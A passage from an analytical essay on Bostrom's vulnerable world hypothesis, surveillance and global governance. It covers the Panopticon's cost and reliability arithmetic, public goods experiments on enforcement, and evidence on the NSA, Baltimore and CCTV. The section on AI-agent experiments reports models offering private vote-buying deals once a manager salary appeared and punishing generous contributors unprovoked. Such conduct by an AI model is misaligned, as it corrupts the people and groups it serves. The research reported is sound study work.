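Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is an accident. People adopt a new technology after ordinary checks, and the checks turn out to be wrong. A physics experiment might start a process that converts the whole planet into "strange matter". Analysts put the chance of this close to zero, but their analyses can have hidden flaws. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons. The yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one lithium isotope would not contribute. In 1942, another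 group had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

Bostrom reserves Type-0 for bad luck. Suppose the Manhattan Project's calculations had left a 1% chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would count that as a Type-2a vulnerability, because the danger would have come from the race as well as the physics.

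### Why milder remedies fall short

Ending technological development would prevent every black ball, but it would require people everywhere to stop inventing things. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks achieving it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research makes more sense. He favors "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems for detecting disease outbreaks. This can delay the danger, but it does not solve the problem if protection remains much harder than destruction.

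How much it would help to change what people want depends on how many of them would have to change. Two superpowers could live safely with the option of a first strike if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Shrinking the apocalyptic residual is much less promising. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing destroyers a new technology would require. The number could be anywhere from one to thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number required lies between the residual's new size and its old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so halving removes about 10% of the risk if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude and about 5% if it covers six.

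Greater altruism would do little about temptations that everybody faces. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person a fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that tempting half of them took a saving of 2%, this would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between the old threshold and 2%.

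Secrecy fails because people can rediscover whatever censors suppress. Controlling materials works for uranium but would not work for glass and batteries. Deterrence is useful against people who fear punishment, but the apocalyptic residual does not fear it, so a sufficiently destructive technology would still be fatal even if the police caught every offender afterward.

### Policing, governance or both

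Bostrom rejects these remedies as general solutions, which leaves him with preventive policing that almost never fails and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Essential | Needed if any state fails to police its own people |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Little help, possibly harmful | Essential |
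| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Usually unnecessary, since states can punish polluters afterward | Needed if states leave the costs to others |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | Little help | Could stop others from rushing ahead while one actor checks |

Policing may make war between states more likely. The bloodiest wars in history depended on modern states' control over their own people through taxation, conscription and propaganda. But surveillance might make it easier to verify disarmament, and Bostrom does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

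Bostrom thinks a dangerous enough biological discovery would require both surveillance within states and global enforcement. If a single malicious use could start a pandemic that kills billions, every state would have to watch its citizens closely. A state that refused would endanger all the others, so some global institution would have to compel it. Even if the state refused because its constitution protects privacy, Bostrom compares it to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven.

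An institution that could do this to a great power would be close to a singleton. It would not have to control much else, since the hypothesis supports only the capacity to deal with the gravest dangers. But the hypothesis does not require the institution to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that one superpower would theoretically suffice if it were dominant enough to impose order on the rest of the world in an emergency.

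### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the AI passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a large monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them, and both AI and humans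 watch the officers for abuses. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers that someone could use the system in other ways.

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world GDP. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and 0.8% at purchasing power parity (about $135 trillion), which adjusts for the lower prices of poorer countries. His claim is therefore slightly wrong on the first measure and right on the second. Market rates seem more appropriate for cameras and computers, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power parity for the officers' wages.

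With about 8.3 billion people in 2026, the same price of $140 per person comes to $1.16 trillion, just under 1% of a world economy of about $120 trillion at market rates. Most of the apparent fall in the share is due to inflation. In today's dollars, $140 would be closer to $180, which would bring the share back to about 1.2%.

The more important uncertainty is the $140 itself, which Bostrom assumes rather than estimates. The actual cost would depend heavily on how often the AI flagged people for human review. If it flagged each person once a year and an officer needed five minutes to review the feed, the whole world would need about 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts every day. If it flagged each person once a day, it would need 83 million, and their wages could easily use up the entire budget. Bostrom expects the system to pay for itself at $140, even without counting the catastrophes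 it might prevent, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime.

### Building it in advance

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build the Panopticon if they waited until a black ball appeared. Such a system would take many years to build, but the police might have only days or hours to respond if a laboratory published a result one week and a blogger explained the next how anyone could use it for mass destruction.

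International agreement could take even longer. Everyone could see the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, and disarmament would have saved trillions of dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited reductions. A greater danger might make states more willing to cooperate, but it might also come with stronger incentives to cheat.

He therefore considers building the system early and keeping it on standby until its full powers are needed. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". Even an unused system is risky, because it is hard to dismantle and a later government might activate it. Designers could reduce the danger with structured transparency, in which no single party can operate the system alone. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", which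 would suppress catastrophic acts while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He points out that designs meant to serve everybody are largely unexplored, because earlier surveillance systems mostly served the regimes that built them, but he does not offer such a design.

Bostrom also replies that the realistic alternative to building a surveillance system early may be building one in a panic after the first disaster. A careful project in calm times could prevent a cruder one later, and so might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. That is possible, but it assumes that the project would stay careful once a crisis came. He adds that the project might be worthwhile even if it increased that risk.

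Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on whether anyone should build the Panopticon, though readers often take it as his recommendation. He writes that a general ability to deal with easy mass destruction would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to favor stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves others to weigh this reason against the opposing arguments he mentions, including despotism, conformity and a world government that falls to a pernicious ideology.

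### How reliable it would have to be

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment could deter. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose that each of them makes one attempt a year, that attempts are independent, and that q is the chance that an attempt gets past the police. The probability of at least one success in a year is

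1 − (1 − q)^8,000 ≈ 8,000 × q

If a single success would devastate civilization, keeping the annual risk at 0.1% requires

q = 0.001 / 8,000 = 0.000000125

The police would have to stop 99.9999875% of attempts, missing only one in 8 million. Even that is not especially safe, because an annual risk of 0.1% adds up to about a 50% chance of devastation within 700 years.

Experience could never confirm that a system was this good. To be 95% confident of it, the police would have to stop about 24 million attempts without a failure, which at 8,000 a year would take 3,000 years. They might do better by combining weaker checks. If an attempt involves seven separate steps, and the system catches 90% of people at each, only one in 10 million gets through all of them. But this works only if the failures are unrelated, and someone who has fooled the cameras once can probably do it again.

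Police can be much less reliable if each act destroys only one city. Suppose devastation means losing 200 cities. Stopping 97.5% of attempts lets through an average of 200 a year, giving a roughly even chance of reaching that threshold in the first year. Stopping 98% lets through 160 on average and reduces that chance to about 0.1%. But at 160 cities a year, the total would pass 200 in the second year. To keep expected losses over a century down to 200 cities, the police would have to stop 99.975% of attempts.

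The system must also avoid accusing too many innocent people. Suppose it raises one false alarm per million person-days, or about one every 2,700 years for each innocent person. With 8 billion people, that is 8,000 false alarms a day, or 365 for every real attempt. Bostrom suggests that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If the police locked up everyone the AI flagged, they would jail more than three times that many innocent people per plotter.

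An officer looks at the feed before anyone responds to an alarm. If the officers dismissed three-quarters of the false alarms, about 91 would remain for each real attempt. But they will sometimes dismiss a real alarm too. Where a single success is fatal, the officers and the AI together can miss no more than one real attempt in 8 million.

### How many people could do it, and how many would

These requirements depend heavily on the assumption of 8,000 attempts a year. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a similar model with different numbers. Sotos, a physician, wanted to know how long civilizations last, partly to explain why astronomers have found no others. His model has two quantities, the number of people or other actors who are able to end civilization (E) and the chance that each of them does so in a given year (P). The probability that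 civilization survives for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

and the time by which it is as likely as not to have ended is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he counted the people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million, about 180,000 of whom had written at least five. If a discovery gave 10,000 people the power to end civilization, and each had a one in 10 million chance of using it in any year, civilization's median survival time would be about 700 years. With 180,000 people it would be less than 40. If the number of capable people grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190.

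Nobody has measured either quantity, so these are not forecasts. Writing five articles on genetic techniques is also a long way from being able to make and deliver a weapon, and Sotos grants that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. The model is more useful for showing how much the risk depends on the inputs. With 180,000 capable people and his figure of one in 10 million, the world would face one attempt about every 55 years instead of 8,000 a year. The police could then keep the annual risk below 0.1% by stopping 95% of attempts. With the inputs that produce 8,000 attempts a year, the surveillance system would have to be more reliable than anyone could verify.

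The historical evidence suggests that few would try to destroy humanity or civilization. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) accept that among 8 billion people at least a handful almost certainly want to. But an individual would find this much harder than a group would, and a group needs shared beliefs. They find three plausible kinds: the belief that the world must end so that a better one can begin, a form of environmentalism that regards humans as a disease, and the philosophical view that ending all life would be a kindness because it would end suffering. Groups have held the first two. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to start an apocalyptic war, tried to acquire biological and nuclear weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

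Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that such groups' ambition has always far exceeded their capability, and that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". Their bar is higher than Bostrom's, since they mean extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilization. But they expect biotechnology to require less and less skill, and think terrorists may eventually be able to use a microbe that threatens humanity. AI seems likely to add to this trend. A system that can explain techniques and plan experiments replaces some of the expertise an attacker would need, although it does not provide materials or a laboratory. In Sotos's terms, AI could raise E even if nobody's motives changed, but it could also lower E by speeding up work on defenses.

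### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

Robin Hanson, whose model of space colonization Bostrom had used, was skeptical of the paper. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he noted that many people in the technology industry believe small groups can do more and more damage, with anything from guns and germs to computer hacking. He had never seen a data series showing this trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a lone person can kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted a standard index of weapon lethality and found that it rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

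This is a strong objection to anyone who says the danger is already growing, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who does not claim a trend. "Easy nukes" would have appeared suddenly, and no one could have predicted them from a graph of past attacks. Cost also matters less to someone who steals a weapon than to the government that paid for it.

Nielsen gives a historical reason to be cautious about judging what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, a top American military adviser in the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, and he assured people, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain thinly coated with an inert oxide. Fire would be almost unknown there. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of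 them could perhaps set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if the example works, the planet is vulnerable for a reason its inhabitants would find absurd until shortly before the disaster.

Nielsen acknowledges that a hypothesis is hard to test when no trend can count against it. Even discovering a cheap way to destroy civilization would not show that such discoveries are almost inevitable. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as it is. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly version without arguing for it. That complaint seems fair, but it does not establish how likely the vulnerable version is.

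Hanson also worries that extreme cases make a poor basis for policy, as in the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law". People can invent unlikely disasters that more governance would prevent and equally unlikely ones that it would cause, with no good way to weigh them against each other. Bostrom responds that the dangers of surveillance and world government are already well known, while the reason he offers in their favor is not. Hanson answers that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look just as hard for new drawbacks.

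### Antidotes

In the simple version of the urn, each ball has a fixed color. Some critics object that the danger of a technology depends on what else people have invented. Vaccines or better protective equipment might make an engineered virus much less dangerous, so some white balls are antidotes to black ones. If every black ball has an antidote, drawing faster might be safer because it would shorten the wait for the antidote. When researchers draw many balls at once, the antidote may even come out with the black ball.

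A small example suggests that drawing many at once would not help much. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one at a time, the black ball comes before the antidote half of the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes in an earlier handful about 45% of the time. The time between the two draws matters more. If the antidote comes ten draws after the black ball, drawing monthly instead of yearly cuts the period of danger from ten years to ten months.

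Inventing an antidote is only one step in a defense. Sotos points out that defenders must also detect the attack, identify the agent, test the remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them, all before the disease takes hold. Faster science speeds up only some of these steps. Attackers can also switch to an agent that needs a different remedy. And a defense may have to work everywhere for as long as the danger lasts, since an attacker has to succeed only once.

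The same critics doubt that the Panopticon would be an antidote. A state may be able to solve a problem but not want to. Many governments, for example, subsidize fossil fuels when they could tax them. A world government would have reasons to suppress inventions that threatened its position, including useful defenses, and to develop powerful weapons for itself. Bostrom says that "effective" global governance would make the problem of a first strike trivial, since the authority could forbid it. This is true if "effective" already means that the authority wants the right things, but that assumes what the critics doubt.

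### The apocalyptic residual

A further objection is that few people want a global catastrophe. Many terrorists have political goals, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and may be less competent, and fewer still have the means. Bostrom can accept all this because, with a vulnerability of the worst kind, almost everybody would by definition have the means, and one person who wanted destruction would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

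The size of the residual still matters for policing. If only one person in 100 million belonged to it, the world would have 80 such people, and the police would have to stop 99.99875% of their attempts instead of 99.9999875%. But the number of false alarms would not fall, so there would now be 36,500 for every real attempt, and the public might be much less willing to tolerate them.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom paid too little attention to who these people are. His *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), a comment in the journal that had published Bostrom's paper, makes two proposals. One is to map possible technologies and their connections in advance, so that researchers can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He thinks such a map is achievable without complete knowledge, just as a good mechanic knows which groups of parts in a car do what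 without knowing every part. He grants that this might fall under Bostrom's own suggestion to assess risks more carefully. The mapmakers would also face Szilard's dilemma, because a map that marks the black balls would help anyone looking for one.

He also proposes studying what draws people into the residual and keeping its numbers down. He suspects that totalitarianism has radicalized a significant share of them. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, surveillance that drifts toward totalitarianism could create more of the people it is meant to stop, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. A novel is not evidence of how common this effect is, and he calls for research to find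 out.

Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would remove only 5% or 10% of the risk applies to a world without effective preventive policing, so it does not answer Ćirković. Once the police stop nearly every attempt, and a single success would be fatal, the annual risk is roughly proportional to the number of attempts. Halving the residual would then halve the risk. If the Panopticon instead turned another 8,000 people into would-be destroyers, the risk would double from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, and the police would have to halve their failure rate to bring it back to 0.1%.

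## Experiments on central enforcement

Hobbes's argument implies that without an enforcer, people will often fail to cooperate even when they would gain from it, and that an enforcer can fix this. Researchers have tested both claims on a small scale, with volunteers in laboratories, farmers in Uganda and, more recently, AI agents.

Most experiments on central enforcement use the public goods game. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which five players each receive 20 units of money and decide how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all five, whatever they contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pool grows from 100 to 150 and each player ends with 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If four players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool grows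 from 80 to 120, each player receives 24, and the free rider, who kept 20, ends with 44. Each unit contributed returns only 0.3 units to the contributor, so a selfish player does best by contributing nothing.

Cooperation in such games tends to decline unless players can punish free riders. With peer punishment, any player can pay to reduce another's earnings. This often helps, but some players let others pay for punishment, and some free riders punish cooperators out of spite or revenge. With central punishment, only one player or official can punish. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) quotes Karl Sigmund, who studies the evolution of cooperation, comparing peer punishment to "a state of anarchy".

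### Choosing an enforcer

Gross and colleagues let players create a central punisher. Everyone began with a punishment power of 1, so a punisher paid one unit to take one unit from the target. Before each contribution, players could give some or all of their power to others. Pooling power in this way can make punishment much cheaper. A player gains 14 units by withholding all 20. Punishers with a power of 1 must spend 14 units to cancel that gain, but one person holding all five players' power needs to spend only three.

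The experiment had 350 participants, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In the 16 groups where everyone's power stayed at 1, contributions started at about half of the endowment and fell by about 0.28 units a round. In the 27 groups that could transfer power, contributions rose by about 0.18 units a round. The experimenters assigned another 27 groups a distribution of power, each copied from one of the groups that could transfer it. These groups did not do significantly better than the groups with equal power.

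Cooperation rose in 17 of the 27 groups that could choose and fell in the other ten. The main difference was whether power went to someone who had reliably punished free riders, so concentrating power was not enough by itself. These people earned less than the group average, so money was not their motive. The players could also take their power back every round, which Hobbes's subjects cannot do.

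Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman ran a larger test with 1,543 members of 50 farming cooperatives in Uganda. Grossman (2011) describes it in detail in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*. Members played in groups of about ten. Each player received ten coins a round, worth about half a day's wage, and the researchers doubled whatever players put into the pool. Some groups played six rounds without punishment. In the others, one player became the monitor after two rounds, by lottery or secret ballot. For the last four rounds, the monitor had no share in the pool but could pay one coin to take three from a player.

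Compared with farmers who had no monitor, those with a randomly chosen monitor contributed 15.0% more and those with an elected monitor 25.4% more. Gains of about this size appeared in the first of the four rounds, before any monitor had punished anyone. The fine was also too small to make a purely selfish farmer contribute everything. With ten players, a coin in the pool returned only about 0.2 coins to its owner, so a farmer who kept all ten coins gained about eight and risked losing three.

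Grossman attributes the advantage of elected monitors to legitimacy. Farmers punished by an elected monitor raised their next contribution by almost a whole coin, compared with 0.57 coins under a randomly chosen monitor. Elected monitors were more often male, wealthy and educated, but these traits did not predict how much others contributed. When Grossman compared monitors who faced similar contributions, he found only weak evidence that the elected ones were stricter. He cannot rule out that voters noticed some other quality that the researchers missed, though the players came from several villages and could not talk to each other.

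Other experiments are less favorable to central authority. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which peer punishment was more effective than central punishment, and notes that elected authorities are an exception. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports that when players' information was unreliable, having a single punisher ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. This result matters for a surveillance state because its information would never be perfect.

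### When the enforcer can profit

Monitors in Uganda could not enrich themselves, since every punishment cost them a coin and earned them nothing. In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) studied a single punisher who could use the power to punish for personal gain. They found a lot of abuse in every version of the game, and punishers with more power became more abusive over time. Making contributions more transparent reduced abuse only when the punisher had a lot of power. Transparency might therefore help restrain a singleton, which would have a lot of power, but that power could also make it more abusive.

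How enforcers are paid also seems to matter. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee, not when they profited from the punishments.

Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) tested whether legal limits on an official's power to punish could keep bribery from reducing cooperation. The official could punish citizens and, in some versions of the experiment, take bribes. Bribery reduced cooperation when the official could punish anyone, because even generous contributors might have to pay to be left alone. It did not reduce cooperation when the rules protected high contributors from punishment, although some free riders still bribed the official to overlook them.

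Elections provide another check. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon found that groups who delegated their contributions to an elected leader usually reached full contribution, mainly because they chose public-spirited leaders and replaced those who fell short. But in some groups, a bare majority used its leader to exploit everyone else.

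### Artificial Leviathan

Researchers can give an enforcer far more power in a simulation than in a laboratory. In an early example, *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) simulated agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agents often failed to cooperate, but they did much better once they could take account of one another's learning and vote for a sovereign that changed their rewards.

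Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate Hobbes's story from the beginning in *Artificial Leviathan*. Nine agents, all run by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each start with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and eat one unit of food a day. Each day an agent can farm, trade, rob or donate. The target of a robbery can fight back or concede. An agent that concedes permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. It can no longer resist when its superior robs it, but it expects its superior to protect it from everyone else.

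All four runs with the standard settings ended with every agent under a single sovereign. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in most detail, this took 21 days. Across 85 runs, most with altered settings, they also compared behavior before and after a sovereign emerged.

| Share of all actions | Before the sovereign | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the target resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
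| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Robbery fell sharply, but trust did not clearly increase. Agents offered more trades under the sovereign but accepted about 30% of them, compared with 33% before.

Much of the outcome was also built into the rules. Because subordinates can never leave, each concession permanently reduces the number of independent agents by one, so eight concessions among nine agents are enough to produce a sovereign. The agents also had instructions to concede only after losing many times to the same robber, and they roughly followed them.

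The initial war was also due in large part to the instructions. An agent with 10 units of land harvests 5 units of food on an average day, five times what it eats, so it has little need to steal. But agents were told that they were self-centered, that glory mattered more than survival, and that robbery, unlike farming, could raise their social position.

Agents' memory strongly affected how long a sovereign took to emerge. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When they remembered only the previous day, a sovereign took more than 90 days to emerge on average, and sometimes none did. Erasing agents' memories whenever their rank changed lengthened the process from 21 days to 36. Varying the number of agents between 5 and 15 had little effect. Changing how aggressive or covetous they were also had little effect, which is surprising in a simulation based on Hobbes.

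In a further test, Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable responses. They had written the instructions so that the most probable response would also be the most rational one. Under a strict version of this setting, the agents only robbed and resisted robbery, and the restriction delayed or prevented a sovereign from emerging. Reason seems to have kept the agents in the state of nature, whereas Hobbes thought it would lead people out.

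### Newer AI agents

Later experiments give AI agents more choice about their institutions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. In the human experiment they adapted, about 93% of participants chose the group with sanctions by the end.

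Meta's Llama 3.3 chose sanctions 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as the humans. It gave only 0.06 punishments for every reward, compared with 1.66 among humans, so its cooperation did not depend much on the threat of punishment. OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem step by step before answering, chose sanctions only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. Choosing sanctions did not guarantee cooperation, since one version of o3-mini, a similar model, chose them every time but contributed only 11 tokens.

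*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a greater difference between AI agents and humans. Adding peer punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 but lowered AI agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some agents punished the most generous contributor in the first round, when they had nothing to retaliate for.

These experiments tested peer punishment. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, instead gave one of five agents, the manager, the power to punish and reward the others. The most striking result was for xAI's Grok 3, which contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. But in this comparison, only the agents with a manager could talk to each other. In a separate test without a manager, talking raised Grok's rate to 95%. Alibaba's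 Qwen Plus reached 62% by talking without a manager and between 56% and 76% with one, depending on how the manager got the role. Conversation may therefore account for most of the apparent effect of enforcement.

Groups that mixed different models give a fairer comparison, because they could talk both with and without an elected manager. With a manager, their cooperation rate was 99% or 100%. Without one, it was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mixture that included Qwen, and barely changed in the one that did not. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude could keep a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager. This is mildly encouraging for Hendrycks's proposed coalition of AIs, but when a group contained both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted toward contributing nothing.

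The agents held elections every five rounds and hardly ever changed their manager. Groups made up of one model never replaced theirs in 27 elections, and mixed groups did in 4 out of 48. Seyedin and colleagues regard this as entrenchment, but in the single-model groups every challenger was a copy of the incumbent, so voters had little reason to switch. The evidence of corruption is better. When the manager's job came with a salary, three models that had never offered private deals for votes began to offer them, two others offered more than before, and only OpenAI's GPT-4o offered none.

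Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times, and most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may behave differently, and small differences in wording can change how any model plays.

### The experimenter as sovereign

In all these studies, the experimenter has final authority and keeps the enforcer within its limits. A monitor in Uganda could take three coins from a player but no more, because the researchers handled the money. Freidin and colleagues could protect high contributors because the official could not change the rules. In *Artificial Leviathan*, software makes every concession permanent. A singleton would have nobody above it to enforce such limits.

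Most of the enforcers also had perfect information about what people contributed, which a surveillance system would have to supply. The groups were tiny, and the stakes were low. Gross and colleagues gave each player 20 units per round, worth half a euro. People might cooperate more readily if their lives depended on it, or they might fight much harder to control the enforcer.

No player in these games could destroy the group. A public goods game measures average cooperation, and one free rider among five only makes the others somewhat poorer. Suppose that agents cooperate 99% of the time, as some of the mixed groups did under a manager. Five agents playing 20 rounds make 100 decisions, so they would defect once on average. If a single defection were fatal and each decision were independent, the group would have only a 37% chance of surviving all 20 rounds (0.99^100). This level of enforcement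 would therefore not be enough against an apocalyptic residual.

Laboratory sessions are also too short to show how far abuse of power would go. Hoeft and Mill found that powerful punishers became more abusive as play continued, but a bad monitor in the Uganda experiment held power for only four rounds.

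## Observation: what mass surveillance has done so far

Nobody has built Bostrom's Panopticon, but governments have collected a whole country's phone records, filmed a city from the air and connected street cameras to facial recognition. Researchers have studied whether such systems stop crimes and planned attacks, and how they affect the power of the governments that run them.

### Bulk telephone records

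After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records gave the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said, and the agency kept them for five years. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analysts could then look up every number in contact with it, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would cover about a million numbers.

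Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program in June 2013. Members of Congress and President Obama then asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, to examine it. The board received classified briefings and a demonstration of the system. Its chairman presented the board's findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014).

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It knew of no case where the program had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The program mostly gave investigators extra leads on people they already knew about, or showed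 that a foreign plot had no American connection. Two of the five members disagreed with some of the analysis and two of the board's twelve recommendations.

This was a review of cases, not an experiment, and seven years is a short time to judge a defense against rare events. If the program had a fair chance to detect 20 plots and uncovered none, its true detection rate could still have been as high as 14%, because a program with that rate would miss all 20 about 5% of the time. But a program that detected nearly every plot would almost certainly have uncovered at least one.

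A system that could also see and hear people might do better than one that knew only whom they called. Still, the NSA had nearly complete records of the kind it wanted, and they did not lead it to unknown plotters, whom the Panopticon would have to find routinely.

### Planes and cameras

Baltimore tried a different kind of surveillance from May to October 2020. Planes flew over the city in daylight and photographed much of it every second. The pictures were too coarse to identify anyone, but analysts could follow a suspect from a crime scene until the suspect passed a street camera or license plate reader. The police wanted help solving murders, nonfatal shootings, armed robberies and carjackings.

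According to RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021), Baltimore's surveillance planes may have helped police solve 11 more serious crimes in six months. They supplied evidence on only 10% of the crimes they were meant to help with. The city had planned to use three planes but never flew more than two, and none flew at night. According to provisional figures in infonews.ca's *Baltimore Police releases report on aerial surveillance test*, halfway through the trial police had made an arrest that closed the case in 21% of cases with aerial images and 16% of similar cases without them.

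RAND also compared cases that police had not solved within a day. Those with aerial evidence had a clearance rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the evidence was not assigned at random. Daylight might explain some of the difference, because witnesses and ordinary cameras also see more then. The flights could also have moved crime into the night or drawn detectives away from other cases, and RAND warned that only a citywide analysis could detect these effects. The trial cost $3.7 million, or about $340,000 for each additional crime solved.

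The planes helped police find suspects after a crime. Cameras on the ground may prevent some crimes, and there is much more research on them. In a meta-analysis, the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues pooled the results of 76 studies to estimate the cameras' average effect. Each study compared crime before and after the cameras were installed, both in the area that got them and in a control area. Crime fell by an average of 13%, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018).

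The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* found that cameras reduced crime when somebody actively monitored them, but it found no reduction from passive systems. Only 6 of 50 studies found that crime had moved elsewhere, and 15 found that nearby areas had also benefited. Car parks showed the largest and most consistent effects. However, a 2017 review that accepted only randomized or natural experiments found no effect in car parks, but reductions of 24% to 28% in streets and some subway stations. That review covered only seven studies, but the disagreement about car parks is a reason not to take the average too literally.

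Even a reliable average would be weak evidence about catastrophic attacks. Cameras probably work largely by discouraging people who would rather not get caught, and people in the apocalyptic residual don't care about getting caught. Piza and colleagues also required every area to have had at least 20 crimes before the cameras arrived, which rules out anything as rare as a plot to destroy a city. Even if surveillance did reduce such attempts by 13%, the 8,000 a year in the earlier calculation would fall only to 6,960, which is almost no improvement when a single success is fatal.

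### Counting attacks that did not happen

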